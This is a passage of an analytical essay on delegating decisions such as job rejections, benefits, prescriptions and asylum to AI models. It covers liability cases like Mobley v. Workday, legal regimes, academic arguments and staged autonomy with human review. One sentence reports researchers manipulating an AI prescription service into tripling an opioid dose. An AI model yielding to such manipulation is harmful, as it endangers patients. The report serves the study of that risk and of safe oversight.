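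The tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer as the airline's own negligent statement, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of its website less than another. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information rather than deciding a claim. But the same reasoning applies at least as well to decisions, since an agency that lets a model reject appeals has chosen to act through it. The American government tried to blame ChatGPT for classifying humanities grants by viewpoint, but this failed for a similar reason.

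It is harder to say whether the software's supplier is also liable, which is the issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched American case. Workday sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application.

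Mobley sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 she also accepted that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers. American discrimination laws can apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. The argument does not depend on whether the software contains a language model.

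Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the amended case continue, including claims under California law from applicants elsewhere in the country. According to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections originated from Workday's operations in California, and the judge found this sufficient at this early stage. If she is right, a supplier could be sued under its home state's law wherever its customers are.

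The current dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to allow this. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Lin had provisionally approved that group in May 2025. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both requests.

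Workday argues that the employers made every decision and each chose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not. This last point is weaker than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. Their accounts therefore can't show whether the features harmed anyone's chances or made no difference. It would be better to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, but Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age.

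No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did. It told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*). SCHUFA used much the same defence, which failed because banks almost always followed a low score. The American case rests on different laws, but evidence of how often recruiters follow the software's rankings could also matter a great deal. Workday's position is much stronger if recruiters often interview people whom the software ranked low than if they almost never do.

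### One bulk approval under three laws

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a job. A model reads each CV, gives it a score with a one-line reason, and proposes interviewing the top 30. The hiring manager looks at the list for four minutes and clicks "approve all". That is 0.4 seconds per applicant, or eight seconds for each of the 30. A woman ranked 212th receives a rejection that evening. The California column in the table assumes the employer is large enough to be covered by the state's privacy regulations.

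| | EU | UK | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the manager's approval count? | Probably not | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Can the employer reject her this way? | Only under an exception | Yes, with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Yes, with notice in advance |
| What can she ask for? | An explanation and, under the contract or consent exception, human review | Information, human review and a chance to contest | An explanation and, unless an exception applies, an opt-out |

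In the EU the employer would struggle to find an exception. Consent is doubtful when a job is at stake, because applicants may feel unable to refuse. The European guidance accepts that automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when tens of thousands of people apply, but a recruiter could read 600 CVs in a couple of weeks. Under the Commission's proposed change, the fact that a person could have done the work would no longer count against the employer. If an outside company's model produced the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that this company may also have made an automated decision.

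In the UK the employer could use the model lawfully, but that could change if the woman's CV explains a gap in her work history by mentioning cancer treatment. If the model takes this into account, the decision is partly based on health data and the stricter rule applies. The employer may not know, because the one-line reason might not mention the treatment.

California's new law on dismissals would not help her because it doesn't cover hiring. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader version that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have. She would have to rely on the privacy regulations and on discrimination law, which would let her sue the employer and, if the theory in *Mobley* succeeds, perhaps the supplier. The employer might also deny her an opt-out, because the privacy regulations allow this for hiring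 tools that only assess someone's ability to do the job, work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully.

A more careful manager could read the 30 applications above the line and the 30 just below it. At eight minutes each, this would take a full working day and give those 60 people a genuine review. Nobody would read the other 540 applications, including the one from the woman ranked 212th, so she could still argue that software alone had rejected her.

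## Which decisions can be handed over, and on what conditions?

Rejecting a job applicant because a model ranked her 212th, without anyone reading her CV, may be legal in Britain, but it isn't necessarily a sensible way to choose staff. People who disagree about handing over such decisions are often comparing the model with different alternatives. A model may look careless compared with an expert who has a whole afternoon to read the file, but rather good compared with an officer who has ten minutes.

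### The case for software

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, want public bodies to compare software with the officials who do the work now. Officials get tired and look for evidence that fits what they already believe. They also differ from one another, so the result of an American disability claim can depend heavily on who processes it. Committees don't reliably help, because groups tend to exaggerate a bias their members share. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) goes further and describes human judgement as itself an opaque algorithm.

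Software can also be cheaper and faster, and it can apply one standard to everyone. When someone finds a fault, the agency corrects one program instead of retraining hundreds of officials, but until then the fault affects every case.

One study projected that a predictive model could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another projected that a model could help inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water-pollution rules. But these models predict things that someone can later observe, such as a new offence or a polluted river. The results are weak evidence about whether a language model can judge that "wait for a form" was good cause for a late claim.

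Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, consider the argument that human weaknesses justify automation far too optimistic for decisions about people. They also doubt that people and machines do better together, and the experiments on human review partly support them. Coglianese and Lai themselves recommend deciding task by task. This seems right, because poor human decisions justify testing a model but don't show that it would do better.

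### Judging a judge by the output

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) applies the comparison with human performance to courts, in a thought experiment about software that did not yet exist. A program and ten average performers complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which came from the program. Volokh would accept the program if it did at least as well as the average performer, however it worked inside. An AI judge would still have to give reasons, and on questions of law the panel would mark how persuasive those reasons were.

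He also proposes a path to promotion. If judges consistently adopt the opinions that a program drafts, the court could eventually let it decide.

Both proposals need stricter tests. A program that makes a disastrous mistake once in 500 cases has a 98% chance of completing ten tasks without one. Persuasiveness is a risky measure for software that can argue either side fluently. Volokh would also use a different test for findings of fact, on which most casework depends. Busy judges may adopt drafts just to save time, so a court should base promotion on independent marking of the drafts rather than on how often judges sign them.

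In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that matching a good judge's rulings is not enough, because a valid judgment must rest on reasons. Even a program that accurately predicted those rulings would be drawing its answers from correlations in legal texts. This objection carries more weight when someone may lose their liberty than when a shop refuses a £15 refund.

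A recent argument for AI judges is based on predictability. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where people write the laws and a model applies them, and where the model can also advise people before they act. An agency could offer similar advice, so that a claimant could ask whether her excuse for missing a deadline would be accepted while she still had time to meet it. The advice would help only if the model gave the same answer later. Some applicants would also try out excuses until one worked.

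### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right against the state and finds none sufficient:

- Accuracy. People are more accurate at some tasks only, and the remedy for a flawed machine may be a better machine.
- Participation. People want to be heard, but a defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm.
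- Reasoned, individual treatment. Officials already take many actions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons.
- Effects on society, including on who holds power. Huq does not think these justify a general right either.

He also questions whether human decision-makers protect dignity. Cary Coglianese's *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes his point that a powerful stranger may judge someone hastily or simply dislike them. Some people would rather have a machine go through their debts or medical history.

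Huq argues that governments should not use machines for morally charged judgements, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which covers due process, privacy and equality as well as statistical accuracy.

That right protects people mainly through the quality of the system, so it is weak when the system fails one person. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. A better program might have avoided it, but Taylor would have struggled to prove that the program was badly calibrated. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems.

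*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines Europe's version of that right, Article 22 of the GDPR. Adam-Prassl considers its different purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to support people's agency by other means and not rely only on a human in the loop.

### Responsibility, discretion and skill

A tribunal can question an official, and her employer can discipline her. Neither is possible with a model, so the organisation has to answer for the model's decisions, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. That may satisfy someone who wants compensation, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who wants to know who thought the decision was right.

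The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, released a framework on 13 October 2026 that divides responsibility more finely. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, a reviewer given two minutes per file would bear little of the blame for a missed error, and the manager who set that pace would bear much more.

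Discretionary decisions are harder to hand over. Coglianese and Lai say an agency must be able to state its goal with mathematical precision, which rules out vague goals such as "reasonableness". An analyst can't build a predictive model for hardship payments with such a goal, because she has nothing definite to optimise. But a language model will answer the prompt "pay if reasonable", so an agency can use one without deciding what "reasonable" means. The agency could first have several experienced officers decide the same fifty cases separately. If they mostly agree, their decisions give it a standard for testing the model; if not, it has a policy question to settle first.

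Handing over work can also erode the skill needed to supervise it. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* reports that the American College of Physicians warns about this. A viewpoint published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians with AI, partly because physicians will lose skill. Two of its authors run a health company and a venture capital firm. Even if the prediction is right on average, a hospital whose doctors were out of practice would have trouble noticing that a new version of the AI was worse, or taking the work back.

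### Five criteria and four decisions

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, would let systems decide without people when decisions are quick, standardised and frequent, the setting is well defined, and a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person, either in the loop or "on the loop", which means monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. Decisions that require high transparency should stay with people.

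Together with the other arguments, this suggests five criteria:

- Reversibility: whether the organisation can restore the person's position in time. Back pay after eight months does not undo an eviction.
- Severity: how bad the worst plausible error is.
- A correct answer: whether a clear rule, a later event or agreement among experts could show that the decision was wrong.
- Volume: whether there are enough similar cases to repay the cost of testing and to reveal rare errors.
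- A working appeal: whether the person learns of the decision and can reach someone able to change it.

| | Refund of £15 | Repeat prescription | Job rejection | Asylum refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes | Not after a serious reaction | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Not after harm in the home country |
| Worst error | £15 lost | Death | Months without income | Torture or death |
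| Correct answer? | Usually | Often | Seldom | On some facts, but seldom on the whole claim |
| Volume | Very high | Very high | High | High |
| Working appeal? | Easy to provide | Only if the patient notices a problem | Usually none | Yes, but with a long queue in the UK |

A shop can safely let software decide refunds. Coglianese and Lai report that eBay's automated system resolves disputes so well that customers who have had a dispute are more inclined to return than those who haven't. That comparison may overstate the system's effect, because frequent buyers probably have more disputes and would return anyway. Customers also don't complain about most small errors. If software refuses 10,000 refunds of £15 each, 5% of them wrongly, and one wronged customer in ten complains and is repaid, the other 450 lose £6,750 in total. The shop keeps that money, so it has little reason to look for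 the mistakes unless someone requires it to check a random sample of refusals.

Wrongly approving a repeat prescription can be worse than wrongly refusing it. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. The writer, an emergency physician who has joined a medical AI company, nevertheless argues that many patients are choosing between AI and no care. Both points are compatible with letting software renew drugs on a short list at an unchanged dose, provided that ordinary code enforces the list and the dose and no message from a patient can alter that code.

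The job rejection fails two of the criteria, because there is seldom a correct answer and usually no appeal. An employer could let software reject applicants for a lorry driving job who have no licence. Beyond such fixed requirements, Huq's limit means the employer shouldn't have a machine rate applicants if nothing measurable tracks how well people do the job.

The asylum refusal is the hardest of the four because human decisions are often poor, as the UK's borders inspectorate found. But nobody has shown that a model does better, and the Home Office may never learn what happens to people after it returns them. A model could look for documents that the officer overlooked, but a person should make any decision to refuse.

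These examples also show that the criteria can conflict. High volume makes automation attractive and easier to test, but it also means that a repeated error affects more cases. Long delays are a reason to decide asylum cases faster, even though the severity of a mistake calls for caution. If an organisation added up scores for the five criteria, a high enough volume could outweigh a risk of death, so severity and irreversibility should each be able to rule out automation regardless of the other scores.

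The decisions that most easily meet the conditions for handover are standardised ones with clear answers, which a rule engine can often make already. A language model is most useful where the evidence is messy, but there the answer is harder to check. Often it will be better to have the model extract the facts and let ordinary code apply the rule.

### A model that may grant but not refuse

Under asymmetric automation, software may make only one of two decisions, usually to grant the request, and people handle the remaining cases. Norway's immigration directorate and some American insurers already work this way. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a Texas law, SB 815, that requires a qualified human reviewer for any finding that care is not medically necessary. The law also lets the state's insurance department audit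 health plans' use of algorithms.

Letting software grant requests but not refuse them suits benefits, where a wrong grant costs the agency money and a wrong refusal can leave someone with nothing. It suits prescriptions less well, because a wrongly approved drug can kill the patient. It fails where places are limited, because software that can only award interviews can still fill all 30 slots and leave the other 570 applicants with no chance, without formally refusing anyone.

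People whose claims the software does not approve may also end up worse off than before, because they may wait longer for a decision. Suppose ten officers each decide 100 benefit claims a week. Software starts granting 600 of the 1,000 weekly claims immediately, and the agency cuts the team to four. The other 400 claims are harder and take 50% longer than the average claim did, so four officers can decide only about 267 a week, and the agency would need six to keep up. After ten weeks, about 1,330 claims are waiting, which is five weeks' work for the four officers.

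Officers may also become more suspicious. If 800 of the 1,000 claims are valid and the software grants 590 of those, only 210 of the remaining 400 are valid. The share of valid claims that officers see therefore falls from four in five to about one in two. Yet the software may have passed over a claim only because the hospital letter was handwritten. The agency could send officers a random tenth of the claims that the software would have granted, unmarked. This would add 60 claims a week to their work, but officers would keep seeing ordinary cases and the agency would find some of the wrong grants. The agency should also set a maximum wait for everyone the software does not approve.

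### Earning authority in stages

Several proposals from 2026 would make a system's authority depend on evidence. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy in medicine. The right-hand column applies them to the repeat prescription.

| Level | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| A0: information | List the patient's drugs and test results |
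| A1: advice | Recommend renewal |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order that a doctor must approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Renew certain drugs without a doctor approving each renewal |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Adjust the treatment over time |

A level applies to one action in one setting, so software could be at A3 for a blood-pressure tablet and remain at A1 for everything else. The hospital would need a "safety case" linking that authority to evidence from its own use of the software, and would downgrade or suspend the software if the conditions were no longer met. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, and their examples don't establish that any system is safe at A3.

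The American Medical Association's (AMA) non-binding October framework holds that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". This leaves more room for delegation than the policy AMA members adopted in June. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* summarises that policy as treating AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

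The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs America's main public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap in November that is also non-binding. It would start with low-risk uses and judge AI by a "better than today" standard, according to The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). That standard is lower for a patient who now gets no care than for one with a careful family doctor. The roadmap also cites a study in which a Microsoft tool diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases correctly, against about 20% for physicians. Under Liu and Liu's approach, that result would not justify letting the tool renew prescriptions, because that is a different task.

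In practice, an agency could extend a model's authority in four stages:

1. Run it in parallel. The model decides real cases without effect, and officers decide them without seeing its answers. A senior officer settles the disagreements without knowing which answer is whose, and checks some of the agreements too, because both may be wrong.
2. Review every case. Officers see the recommendation, and nothing takes effect until they approve it. The agency counts the model's errors before officers correct them, since that is the rate it will face without them. Utah's prescription pilot started at this stage.
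3. Review a sample. The model's decisions take effect, and officers check a random selection plus all cases of the riskiest kinds.
4. Allow autonomy, with continued sampling and a written trigger for withdrawal.

The number of cases needed depends on how rare severe errors must be. To be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases with no severe errors. A large retailer might collect that many refund cases in a day, but a small charity that awards 40 grants a year would need 75 years, so it has no statistical basis for full autonomy.

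The agency should withdraw the model when errors reach a set number. Suppose the model normally gets 2% of cases wrong and officers check 200 random decisions a week, finding about four errors on average. If the agency withdraws the model whenever they find nine or more, it will do so about once a year by chance, even though the error rate hasn't changed. If the true error rate rises to 6%, the check has about an 85% chance of catching it in the first week. The agency should also withdraw the model after a single error of a specified kind, such as renewing a drug to which the patient is allergic. A new model version should go back to the parallel run.

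Withdrawing the model also requires people who can take over its work. An agency that has dismissed most of its officers can switch the model off, but it will have too few people to handle new claims.

### What the public accepts

A well-tested system can still fail if people reject it. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call this preference for human deciders when algorithms generally perform better "algorithm aversion". The preference isn't always a mistake, since someone may reasonably want a decider who can make an exception.

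Survey answers are hard to use unless people know what they would be giving up. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but we can't tell from that what they would choose after six weeks on a waiting list. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, tested such trade-offs by asking consumers whether they wanted a person or an algorithm to decide cases with different stakes, and varying which was more accurate, faster or cheaper. Those surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people now think of language models.

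More recent evidence comes from what people do. According to the Los Angeles Times article, one in three Americans now use AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct their care, twice the share a year earlier. Few applicants in the Philippine recruitment experiment objected to talking to an AI. But patients can ignore a chatbot's advice, and a recruiter still judged the applicants, so neither finding shows that people would accept being turned down by software.

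Coglianese expects some people may eventually demand machine decisions, especially where the alternative is a perfunctory hearing or a wait of several years. Researchers could test this by surveying benefit claimants on whether they would prefer an immediate decision by software or a human decision in six months. They would have to ask about approvals and refusals separately, because people who welcome an immediate approval by software may still want a person to review their claim before it is refused.
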